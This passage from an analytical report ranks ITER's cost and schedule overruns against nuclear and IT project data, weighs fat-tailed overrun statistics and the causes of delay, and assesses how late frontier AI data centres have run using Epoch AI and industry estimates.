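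Eliasson points out that overruns can appear even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten possible railways would each cost €100 million, and engineers' estimates are randomly up to 20% too high or too low. A ministry funds the three with the lowest estimates. Those estimates will average about €87 million, so the chosen railways will overrun by about 15%, even though the ten estimates were right on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It shows that an average overrun does not prove deception, contrary to the 2002 study's reasoning. But estimates would have to be extremely uncertain for the winner's curse to produce overruns as large as those of nuclear plants.

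The dispute over samples matters more to a forecaster than the dispute over causes. A forecaster can correct an announced budget without knowing whether its writers were dishonest, overconfident or unlucky, provided that the budget comes from the same process as the earlier ones. But if the sample of past projects is biased, the correction will be wrong.

### Fat tails and unstable averages

Another problem with averages is that overruns often have a fat tail, meaning extreme ones are far more common than a bell curve implies. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined this with 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to share records. Those firms provided data on 2,739 projects, as some included their clients' projects as well as their own. The other 2,653 projects came from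 American government agencies, through freedom of information requests.

The researchers had estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. They divided the actual cost by the estimate, so 1 means on budget and 2 means a 100% overrun. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. About one project in ten cost more than twice its estimate. The largest overrun was on a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

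For ratios above 2, the data fit a power law. In a power law, the chance that a project's ratio exceeds some value x shrinks as a fixed power of x:

chance of exceeding x = constant × x^−(α − 1)

The lower the exponent α, the fatter the tail, meaning that extreme results become rarer more slowly. The best fit was α = 2.3, so every doubling of x multiplies the chance of exceeding x by 2^−1.3, or about 0.41. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41% would cost more than four times as much as estimated, and about 16% more than eight times. Under a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, fewer than 1% of the projects above 2 would exceed 4, and practically none would exceed 8.

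The researchers also tested a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided too but always has a finite mean. They rejected it but did not reject the power law. They found similar tails for small and large projects and for different types of IT system, so the pattern does not seem to come from mixing unlike projects.

A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 2. If projects are grouped into bands with ratios of 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, and so on, the ratios double from each band to the next. When α is exactly 2, the number of projects halves from each band to the next, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. The bands go on forever, so the mean is infinite. When α is below 2, each band adds more than the previous one, so the mean is also infinite. At 2.3, each band adds only about 81% as much as the previous one, and the total is finite. The variance, which measures spread by squaring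 distances from the mean, is still infinite at 2.3, because it is finite only when α is above 3.

Any finite sample of projects has an average, even when the underlying mean is infinite. But that average does not converge as researchers add projects, because a new extreme case eventually raises it. With an α of 1.8, a sample a hundred times larger would typically have an average about three times as high.

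For example, *Regression to the tail* reports that every Olympic Games since 1960 has gone over budget, by an average of 172% in real terms, and that the overruns follow a power law with an infinite mean. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's later average of 157% comes from the same distribution, so neither average reliably predicts the overrun of the next Games. The shape of the tail is also uncertain because there have been only about thirty Games since 1960.

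The researchers' claim that the average IT overrun "does not exist" is too strong, because their best-fitting exponent of 2.3 implies a finite mean. The exponent fell below 2 only when they fitted just the far end of the tail, starting at a ratio between 7.1 and 18.8. Real overruns also have a limit, because owners run out of money or cancel the project. The data exclude cancelled projects. It is safer to conclude that averages are unstable in fat-tailed data, and that percentiles such as the P50 and P80 are better guides because one extreme project barely changes them.

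The researchers suggest that the fat tail may arise because trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no links to others. In each run, one random component went over budget, and its overrun spread to every component connected to it. Across 5,000 runs, project costs had a power-law tail. This shows that the mechanism can produce such a tail, but the simulation let a single component cost up to 280 times its budget, which made extreme results easy to produce. At ITER, misshapen sectors of the vacuum vessel similarly delayed later work that depended on them.

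The IT projects were much smaller than ITER. Their average estimated cost was $6.6 million, and the largest was under $600 million, so their percentages should not be applied to a fusion reactor. But if cost overruns on nuclear projects have a similarly fat tail, a fourfold increase would be uncommon but not extraordinary.

### ITER among nuclear projects

Nuclear projects are the closest large comparison group for ITER. Oxford Global Projects, a research and consulting firm, compiled their results in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, a report for a Swiss energy foundation. The cost data cover 194 power plants and 22 waste facilities, and the schedule data cover 200 projects. The firm measured all overruns against the final business case at the decision to build.

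| Percentile | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | 67% | 40% |
| P65 | 132% | 77% |
| P80 | 202% | 104% |
| P85 | 240% | 127% |
| P90 | 281% | 145% |
| P95 | 427% | 163% |

Cost overruns range from −30% to 1,900%. The researchers combined power plants with waste facilities because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. With only 22 waste facilities, the test could easily have missed a difference, but this has little effect on the table because nine-tenths of the cost data come from power plants. The researchers had planned to use only early reactors, which they expected to be riskier, but included later ones after finding that overruns had not improved over time.

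ITER's place in this group depends on the figures chosen. For example, if its budget grew from €5 billion to between €18 billion and €22 billion, the overrun is 260–340%. The lower end is about halfway between the P85 and the P90, so it ranks near the 87th percentile. The same method gives these ranks for other comparisons:

| ITER comparison | Overrun | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's construction cost, 2010 to 2025 estimates, 2008 prices | 142% | 67th |
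| Whole project, €5 billion to €18–22 billion, price years unclear | 260–340% | 87th–92nd |
| Europe's share of the original €5 billion, compared with its 2025 estimate | About 600% | Above 95th |
| Deuterium-tritium operation, measured from 2010 | 74% | 64th |
| First operation, 2020 to 2034, measured from 2006 | 100% | 79th |
| First operation, 2016 to 2034, measured from 2006 | 180% | Above 95th |

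The 67th percentile is probably too low. It is based on Europe's construction cost since 2010, which has the best data, but ITER's members had already committed to the project in 2006.

Measuring the overrun from 2006 uses the right starting point but worse data. Europe's present share of the original €5 billion estimate would be about €2.3 billion, and its construction estimate is now €16.0 billion in 2008 prices. The price year of the €5 billion is unclear, but prices would need to have risen by more than a third between that year and 2008 to bring the overrun down to the 95th percentile for nuclear projects. Changes to the machine account for some of the growth, and Europe's original costs may not have matched its share exactly. Even so, ITER's cost overrun seems more likely to be in the worst tenth than near the 67th percentile.

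ITER's schedule overrun is harder to rank because ITER has no exact equivalent of a power plant starting to sell electricity. Measured to the nearest milestone, the start of deuterium-tritium operation, its percentage overrun is only somewhat worse than that of the median nuclear project. This is partly because the original schedule was so long that a 12-year delay is a modest percentage of it.

ITER's overrun is worse when measured to first operation, although that milestone has changed. The table's figure of 100% is too low because it counts the schedule from 2006, while the target date was set in 2010. Measured from July 2010, the overrun is 151–162%, depending on when in 2034 research begins. That would put ITER between the 92nd and 95th percentiles.

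These ranks are provisional, because ITER is far from finished and nearly all the other projects were complete. If Europe's construction estimate rose by another fifth, its overrun since 2010 would go from 142% to about 190%, and its rank would move from the 67th to the 77th percentile. ITER has 13 years left before deuterium-tritium operation, which is longer than many large projects take from start to finish.

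### Other scientific machines

Utilities usually order nuclear power plants to produce electricity with technology that already works, while ITER is an experiment that nobody has built before. Other one-off scientific facilities might therefore be a better comparison, but nobody seems to have published a large table of their overruns.

There are no finished fusion power plants to learn from, so STEP, the British programme to build a prototype, combines results from nuclear fission, space missions, transport and large scientific facilities, including ITER and CERN (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026, *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*). ITER is therefore already part of the evidence for forecasting the next fusion project. Woodruff and colleagues call this mixture the only practical option at present, but they question how well risks carry over from one field to another.

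The individual cases they and others cite are not encouraging. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business, which would put it above the 95th percentile of overruns for nuclear projects. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a much smaller American fusion machine, was cancelled after its costs rose far above early estimates that outside experts had validated, according to Woodruff and colleagues. Reviewers later blamed severe underestimates of how hard the novel parts would be to make, correct and inspect. ITER had similar trouble with its vacuum vessel and thermal shields.

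ITER does not look exceptional next to these two machines, but two cases cannot establish what is normal for scientific facilities, especially when both are well known for their cost growth. The stellarator was cancelled, whereas ITER has so far continued despite its overruns. The larger datasets usually leave out cancelled projects because they have no final cost, even though their sponsors may have lost everything they spent.

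### The bias in famous examples

Well-known examples of disastrous projects are not a random sample of large projects. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* lists the Sydney Opera House, which overran by 1,400%, and the Channel Tunnel, which overran by 80%. Both overran by more than the median nuclear project. Power lines that come in 3% under budget are less well known, although the Boston study suggests that such projects are common.

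The nuclear data show how large this effect can be. Suppose journalists wrote only about the fifth of nuclear projects with the worst cost overruns. Those overruns are all above 202%, and their median is 281%, which is the P90 for all nuclear projects. Someone who judged nuclear projects from the news would therefore expect an overrun of about 281%, more than four times the true median of 67%. ITER's headline growth of 260–340% is close to that figure, so ITER could be typical of notorious nuclear projects without being typical of nuclear projects in general.

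The bias is probably smaller for ITER than in this example, because ITER would be famous even if it were on budget. Its members include China, Russia and the United States, and few scientific projects have cost as much. Choosing it for its size or its science would not select directly for a large overrun, but people who mention it in an argument about overruns have almost certainly chosen it because of its overrun.

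Notorious cases are still useful for finding causes. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* traces the Opera House's problems to poor or missing cost estimates, a partly unspecified design with unsolved technical problems, and a long construction period. ITER shares at least the unfinished design at the start and the long construction period.

Successful projects can also be misleading examples. Flyvbjerg and Gardner admire the Empire State Building, which took just over a year to build in 1930–31. A developer who treated it as typical would expect far too little delay, just as one who treated ITER as typical would probably expect too much.

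## Why do some kinds of project overrun more than others, and which causes do AI data centres share?

Nuclear plants overrun by far more than solar farms, and whether a data centre is more like a nuclear plant or a solar farm depends on what causes overruns. ITER has had nearly all of the causes that researchers propose. Data centres clearly share two of them: optimistic planning, and dependence on a few shared systems, above all the power supply. They have most of the others in a weaker form.

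### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Planners who expect things to go well leave out time and money for the things that usually go wrong. In an interview in KHL's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg applies this even to overruns that seem to have a physical cause. A realistic budget for a railway tunnel would allow for unexpected rock, because tunnellers have met it many times before, but a builder who hits it may blame the geology for the overrun.

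This argument can be used to attribute any overrun to optimism, because in hindsight any surprise looks like something the planner should have expected. Better evidence that planners are optimistic is that their errors are mostly underestimates. If the ground were merely hard to predict, about as many tunnels would come in under budget as over.

A low budget can also be deliberate, because it makes approval more likely and owners seldom abandon a half-built project. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

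Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued about these two explanations in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. Flyvbjerg doubted that experts would keep making the same innocent mistake for decades. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that experts often fail to learn from other people's mistakes. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate, and that deliberate understatement matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. Their view is plausible but hard to test, because both causes produce budgets that are too low. The direct evidence for deliberate understatement is mostly testimony like the engineer's.

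Optimism at ITER is well documented. Its managers admit to it, and the 2016 baseline was a best case. The evidence for deliberate understatement is weaker. World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline* reported Barabaschi's 2023 statement that the staff now faced problems instead of sweeping them "under the carpet". This suggests that people at ITER played down bad news during construction, but it does not show that anyone set the 2006 budget low on purpose.

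A company that finishes a data centre every year or two soon learns whether its estimates are too low, which should limit its optimism. Newcomers have no past projects to check their estimates against. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that checks construction against satellite images, argues that lists of publicly announced projects lean towards speculative ones from inexperienced developers and miss much of what the largest cloud companies build for themselves. If so, announced dates are probably more optimistic than the industry's plans as a whole.

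### Public and private owners

Flyvbjerg thinks governments prepare megaprojects somewhat worse than companies do. *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter* (Jakobsen and Mortensen, 2026), a Danish interview from September, quotes him as saying that public decision-makers have less "skin in the game" because they do not risk their own money, face an election within four years, and seldom answer for failures. Apart from incentives, he said, some projects are so risky and unprofitable that only a government will build them. ITER is surely one of these, so its overrun may be due more to the kind of machine it is than to its public ownership.

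The statistics give Flyvbjerg's view only weak support. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) compared 15 bridges and tunnels. The four with private owners overran by 34% on average, the three owned by state companies by 110%, and the eight under ordinary public ownership by 23%. With so few cases, the gap between private and ordinary public ownership could easily be chance.

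The much larger study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues is only weak evidence that private projects overrun less than public ones. Private projects cost 1.4 times their estimates on average and public ones 2.1 times, but the medians were almost the same, at 0.9 and 1.0, and the tails of the two distributions did not differ significantly. Private firms also supplied their records voluntarily, so those with embarrassing results could decline.

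Private owners have a clear financial reason to finish quickly. *The $14.2 million question*, by the consultancy Kaizen, estimates that a one-month delay to a 60-megawatt AI data centre costs its developer $14.2 million, of which $10.8 million is lost rent. A six-month delay cuts the project's annual rate of return from 17.1% to 8.8%. An owner with that much at stake will often pay extra to save time. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* reports that long waits for grid connections have led developers to alternatives such as on-site gas turbines. These may protect the schedule while adding to the cost.

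A company with a reason to finish early may still announce a date it doesn't believe, however, because an early date and a low price can help it attract investors and customers, and the embarrassment comes later. In his 2021 paper on biases, Flyvbjerg applies his theory to business too, putting big corporate projects under the same high pressure as government ones. Some announcements have proved optimistic. Oracle moved several sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, and Tolomia (2026) reports that a Michigan campus announced at $7 billion obtained its financing at $16 billion. Neither case proves intent to mislead, since honest optimism or a change of plan could have had the same result.

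### First-of-a-kind designs

People building something for the first time have no record of how long it takes, and may discover its faults only after making it. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) studied 219 projects and found that those seen as unique performed significantly worse. The study measured perceived uniqueness, so the cause may be that the projects really were new, or that their managers ignored useful experience from elsewhere.

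Much of ITER was new. Its most powerful magnets use wire made from a compound of niobium and tin. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, reports that before ITER the world made about 15 tonnes of this wire a year, and ITER needed several hundred tonnes. Nine suppliers raised output to as much as 100 tonnes a year and made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, which would have taken more than 45 years at the old rate. The effort succeeded, but ITER's members had to build up the industry before they could finish the magnets.

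Data centre builders seldom face anything like that. According to McKinsey's *The capex crucible*, standard designs have become one of the main ways to build large data centres quickly. The newest sites are novel in their scale and their chips. A new generation of chips can need more power and cooling per rack than the building's designers planned for. CMiC (2026), which sells construction software, reports that data centres have more design changes than other buildings, because tenants revise their computing plans and utilities revise the grid connection late in construction.

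ITER's switch to a tungsten wall caused a similar problem. Factories had already made more than half of the blocks that the wall panels attach to, so designers are making the new panels thicker or thinner to fit. A data centre's owner can avoid this problem more easily, by keeping older chips in the older halls and putting new ones in the next hall.

### Long exposure to outside shocks

The longer a project lasts, the more can happen to it. Saïd Business School gives Flyvbjerg's example of a once-a-century pandemic, which has a 10–15% chance of occurring during a project that takes 10 to 15 years, compared with 3% for a three-year project. By the same reasoning, the chance is about 25% over the 29 years from the start of ITER's construction to deuterium-tritium operation. A pandemic did occur during ITER's construction, followed by the war in Ukraine.

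The 2004 transport study put a number on the link between time and cost. For 101 projects that took less than 13 years, the best-fitting line was:

cost overrun in % = 0.4 + 4.64 × years from decision to opening

This line predicts an overrun of about 10% for a two-year project and about 47% for a ten-year project. But duration accounted for only 12% of the variation in overruns, and the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points a year. The slope also probably overstates what a longer planned schedule would add, because it is based on actual durations, which include any delay. A problem such as a flooded tunnel can cause both the delay and the extra cost.

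Results for IT projects conflict on the effect of duration. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that each extra year added 4.2 points to the average cost risk of public-sector projects. The later study of 5,392 projects found no significant difference between short, medium and long ones.

A frontier data centre takes less than two years to build, which leaves much less time for a pandemic or war to disrupt the work. But AI hardware changes faster than fusion technology, so more can change in each year of construction. Companies are also building many sites at once, and a single shortage of electrical equipment can delay all of them, so short schedules reduce the risk to each site more than the risk to the industry as a whole.

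### Modularity and speed

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) combines several of these causes in arguing that projects succeed when they consist of repeated units and are built quickly. Builders learn from each unit and do the next one better, and a mistake in an early unit costs little. Each unit can start operating as soon as it is finished, so the owner earns money early. A short schedule also leaves less time for shocks.

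One of his examples is Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, planned as 21 blocks, each able to operate once it was finished. Construction began in late 2014, and the first part was in production within a year. A nuclear reactor that is 95% complete, by contrast, produces nothing. Japan's Monju reactor opened in 1995 and shut down after a fire a few months later. In 2016 the government decided to close it permanently, after spending $12 billion on a plant that had generated almost no electricity.

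Divisibility can greatly affect how much of a project is ready on time. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being ready on time. If the machine needs all of them to run, its chance of starting on time is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If the 20 parts are instead data halls that can each run alone, on average 95% of the capacity will be ready on time.

Some of ITER's assembly work is repetitive, and the team has become faster at it. Assembling and installing a module of the vacuum vessel took 18 months in 2021. After the repairs, the first two modules took 7.5 and 6.5 months. Practice was only part of the reason, since the team had also used the repair period to revise its procedures and had ordered a second machine for tilting heavy parts upright. However quickly each module is installed, ITER cannot hold a plasma until all nine are in place.

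Flyvbjerg's own data do not always support the argument. The 2004 study tested and rejected the idea that roads and railways overrun less than bridges and tunnels because they can open in stages. Railways overran by 45% on average, and bridges and tunnels by 34%. Programmers usually divide software into modules, yet *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, found that IT projects were riskier than 22 other project types, mainly because of extreme overruns. Dividing a project into units helps much less when the units depend on each other.

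The favourite comparison, between solar farms and nuclear plants, cannot isolate the effect of modularity either, because solar panels are also mass-produced, familiar and free of nuclear licensing. Only three of the Tesla factory's 21 blocks were complete at its grand opening in 2016, which is evidence that the project started fast but not that all of it finished on time.

Data halls and racks still fit the theory well. Flyvbjerg lists server farms among the things that builders can easily scale up, and he said in the 2026 interview that data centres should be treated as a series, in which the same or a closely related project is built hundreds of times. But learning takes time, and in the same interview he recalled advising Denmark's regions to build one large new hospital and learn from it before starting the next, but they did not. An AI company that starts ten sites in the same year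 will learn less from the first than one that builds them one after another.

Speed can also do harm. Flyvbjerg warns against fast-tracking, or starting construction before the design is finished, and says bespoke projects done fast are likely to be of low quality. Flyvbjerg and Budzier concluded from their work on dams that cutting the planning phase to save time leads to failure. ITER began construction with an unfinished design, and the late changes in data centres suggest that their builders do something similar. Data-centre builders can correct a mistake in the next building, so their risk is smaller than ITER's, but it remains.

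### Is a training cluster one big machine?

One possible argument against the comparison with solar farms is that a gigawatt training cluster is a new and tightly coupled machine. The engineering company Bechtel argues, according to Duke University, that an AI campus is a single system in which power generation, substations, water treatment and cooling must all work together with the computers. The electrical systems alone can be about as costly and complex as the rest of a large data centre, according to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet.

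A fault spreads further when it starts in a component that many others depend on. In the simulation of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, one component was linked to 75 others and another to 25, while most had few links or none. ITER's misshapen vessel sectors caused so much delay because many other parts depend on the vessel.

In a data centre, a rack has few such links. Technicians can replace a faulty one while the rest keep working, and training software regularly saves its progress, so a broken chip usually delays a training run only briefly. But the substation, the gas pipeline and the main cooling plant are linked to everything. CMiC cites a 2025 Wood Mackenzie survey in which the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, which is longer than the largest sites take to build. A developer who ordered a transformer on the first day of construction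 would open late, unless the site could use another source of power in the meantime.

A second invented example shows how this weakens the case for modularity. A site has ten halls, each with a 95% chance of being ready on time, but all ten need the same substation, which has a 70% chance. The owner can expect 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, of the capacity on time. Even if every hall were certain to be ready on time, that would rise only to 70%.

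Repeating a design can spread its faults as well as the lessons learned from building it. ITER replaced the cooling pipes on its vessel's thermal shields after inspectors had found only three leaks. A flaw in the cooling plates of a standard rack could likewise appear in every data hall that uses the rack.

The objection is therefore right about the shared systems, because late power can delay a whole data centre as badly as a late vacuum vessel delays ITER. But most other faults will put only part of a data centre out of use. A cluster with 80% of its chips can still do the planned training run in roughly 25% more time, if the network between the chips is working, whereas ITER cannot operate with 80% of a vacuum vessel.

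### Safety licensing

Licensing delays a project when a regulator must approve one step before the builder may take the next, or asks for changes after the parts have been made. ITER had to stop assembly for this reason in 2022. It still needs the French regulator to accept two sets of documents before it can weld the vessel, and planned to submit the second in 2026. It has also proposed a phased process, with fixed points at which work must wait for an updated safety case. ITER should then not have to prove everything at the start, but work could be delayed at each of those points.

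A commercial data centre needs planning permission and often generator permits, which can delay it, but no nuclear regulator checks its assembly step by step. Some sites could face nuclear regulation, because McKinsey lists small nuclear reactors among the power sources developers are considering. A data centre that relied on its own new reactor would take on much of ITER's licensing risk and some of its first-of-a-kind risk.

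### Divided ownership

When several owners each control part of a project, nobody can easily move money or work to where the project needs it most. ITER's divertor, an extreme case, consists of 54 units. Japan makes one set of heat-absorbing targets, Europe the other set and the supporting bodies, and Russia the central domes, while a Chinese-led group assembles the units. ITER wrote in its 2023 annual report that the new baseline "critically depends on the timely delivery of in-kind components". Politics can interfere with those deliveries, although Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has its role in the project despite EU sanctions.

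Having several owners occasionally helps. World Nuclear News reports that ITER moved two of the vessel's sectors from Europe to Korea in 2016. This was possible only because Korea was already making two others.

Several companies may share a private data centre project. One develops the site, another rents it and fills it with chips, a third lends the money, and a utility supplies the power. Their contracts usually include penalties for delay, and Kaizen's estimate of the cost of one late month includes $1.2 million in such penalties. ITER's members have no comparable claim on each other. The utility has the weakest incentive to avoid delay, because it has other customers to serve and loses much less than the developer if the connection is late.

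### Which causes ITER and data centres share

The ratings below are judgements about how strong the evidence is that each cause is present. The last column gives the reason for each rating of a commercially owned frontier data centre.

| Cause | ITER | Commercial data centre | Reason for the data centre's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Strong | Strong | Announced dates often assume that power and equipment arrive on time |
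| Deliberate understatement | Weak | Weak | Companies gain from early dates and low prices, but there is little proof of intent |
| First-of-a-kind design | Strong | Weak | Buildings follow standard designs, but chips and scale keep changing |
| Long exposure to shocks | Strong | Weak | Construction is short, though one shortage can affect many sites |
| One indivisible machine | Strong | Weak | Halls can open one by one once they have power |
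| Tight coupling | Strong | Strong | Every hall depends on the same power and cooling systems |
| Safety licensing | Strong | Absent | Ordinary permits apply, unless the site has its own reactor |
| Divided ownership | Strong | Weak | Several companies share the work, but contracts penalise delay |

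## How late have AI data centres been?

Most of the causes of ITER's delays also affect data centres, but less strongly, so data centres should run less late than ITER. The results so far fit this. The largest sites have mostly missed their forecast dates by a few months, although at least one big project may be years late.

### How long the largest sites take to build

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three milestones at each site. It dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. It dates first operation from the earliest sign that the site is drawing power, or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. If the images show only a completed roof, it adds 150 days for fitting out the interior and installing the racks. The last milestone is one gigawatt of total power capacity, enough for about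 a million American homes.

A site's total power is its IT power, which runs the computing hardware, plus the power for cooling and other supporting equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 times elsewhere. A site therefore needs roughly 710 to 830 megawatts of IT power to reach a gigawatt in total. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

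Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years. The range combined actual start dates with forecast finish dates, because no site in the dataset had reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI published it that November. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) described the range as the time from construction to operation, but the first buildings on a site open much sooner. Colossus 2, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, was running its first chips less than eight months after land clearing began. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 16 months.

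Epoch AI's dataset had 13 sites at launch and 99 by late November 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Those 99 sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. The data can therefore show how long serious projects take, but not how many announced projects never start.

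### The five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

In the same 2025 article, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass one gigawatt of total power in 2026, and gave a month for each. Every site missed its month, and two were still below a gigawatt in early December.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | IT power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
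| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | No | 636 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | No | 676 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Probably November 2026 | 824 MW |

New Carlisle was the first data centre to reach a gigawatt. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates this to March 2026, based on satellite images. A separate data series from Epoch AI is consistent with that date and shows the site's computing capacity rising by almost half on 23 March. By October the site had more than a gigawatt of power for IT equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

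Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts IT power at xAI's Colossus 2 site at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 megawatts by mid-June, so the site's total power passed a gigawatt between those dates. xAI had projected that reaching a gigawatt would take 12 months from land clearing. It took between 13 and 15.5 months, an overrun of roughly 10–30% on one of the most aggressive schedules in the industry.

The date for Abilene is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that Oracle told investors on 10 September it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Each building uses about 147 megawatts of total power, so the site needs a seventh to pass a gigawatt. Oracle gave no date for the last two, and Epoch AI assumes that they opened on 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in April 2026 it had already moved its date for those two buildings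 from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts was running.

Prometheus was late partly because of its power supply. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, twelve of the weatherproof tents that Meta uses as data halls looked complete in August but were still waiting for connections to gas power plants. Part of the shortfall arose because Epoch AI decided in April that six buildings it had been counting did not belong to the AI project. Epoch AI now projects that Prometheus will pass a gigawatt in 2027.

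Epoch AI seems to have overestimated both the size of Fairwater Atlanta and the speed of its construction. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the last two buildings opened in June, about three months later than forecast. It puts the site's total power at about 760 to 890 megawatts and projects no further growth.

These delays are not directly comparable with ITER's, because Epoch AI made its forecasts when all five sites were well under way. In November 2025 Abilene had about eight months to go, which became twelve. That four-month slip adds only about 15% to the schedule measured from land clearing in May 2024. The forecasts were also Epoch AI's own, not the companies' promises, although it based them partly on dates in permit applications.

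Permits allow a more direct check for two of the Abilene buildings. According to Cleanview, the developer Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026, but they were still not online in June, though Epoch AI thinks they opened in late May. By either account, they were at least two months late on a twelve-month plan.

### Estimates of how many projects are late

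Five giant sites are a small sample, but several firms have tried to measure delays across the industry. Sightline Climate, which sells research on energy markets, found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Sightline counted 140 projects due in 2026, with a combined capacity of 16 gigawatts, nearly three times what developers built in 2025. It expected 30–50% of these projects to be late.

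The 2025 figure measures actual delays, but the 2026 figure is a prediction that Sightline published in February, based on how far the projects had got. Only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction, and a large site usually needs more than a year after getting its permits to get power. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed where their electricity would come from. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) adds that some of the late projects may never be built.

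SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, reached a similar figure by a different method. Its analysis for the *Financial Times* suggested that about 40% of US AI data centre projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. The companies denied that their projects were behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

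The most pessimistic figures come from *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a paper from Oxford University's Smith School and the financial firm Marex. It found that developers in four markets delivered between 38% and 70% of the expected capacity.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Share | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest North American markets, 2024 | Over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | "Expected" is capacity under construction, some of it probably due later |
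| Five main European cities, 2024 | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Deliveries cover only nine months |
| Europe, 2024–2025 | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | Seems to set one year's deliveries against the next year's forecast |
| Asia-Pacific, 2024 | About 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | "Expected" is a sixth of the growth projected up to 2030 |

None of the four rows is based on tracking a list of projects from their promised dates to their actual ones. Small changes in method also change the shares a lot. If deliveries in the five European cities had continued at the same pace for the rest of the year, the share would have been about 70% instead of 52%. Asia-Pacific capacity is projected to grow from 32 to 57 gigawatts in six years. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it would add only about 3.2 gigawatts in the first year, and the share would be about 50% instead of 38%.

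The numbers also cover all kinds of data centres, mostly in 2024, before any gigawatt site had opened. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) is therefore a much stronger claim than the table supports. The paper cites an estimate that half of the projects due in 2026 may be late, but that estimate comes from Sightline, so it isn't independent confirmation.

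The paper's example of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme is out of date. Ansar and colleagues list it under "outright cancellations" because by mid-2025 its goal for the year had shrunk to one small data centre. The programme's Abilene site now has an estimated 824 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reported in 2026 that building had begun across the United States, with enough time left to finish by 2029.

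### SemiAnalysis's reply

By the spring of 2026, Sightline's forecast had become a claim that half of the year's American data centres would be late or cancelled. Bloomberg used the firm's data in an article on 1 April, and other outlets soon published stronger versions of the story. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed the claim in a SemiAnalysis article, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

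Knuhtsen and colleagues' main objection is that Sightline's list seems to lean towards speculative announcements, which are the most likely to be delayed. Bloomberg's version had about 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026, of which about 5 were under construction. They infer the bias because, they say, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use. If they are right, late projects make up a larger share of Sightline's list than of the industry.

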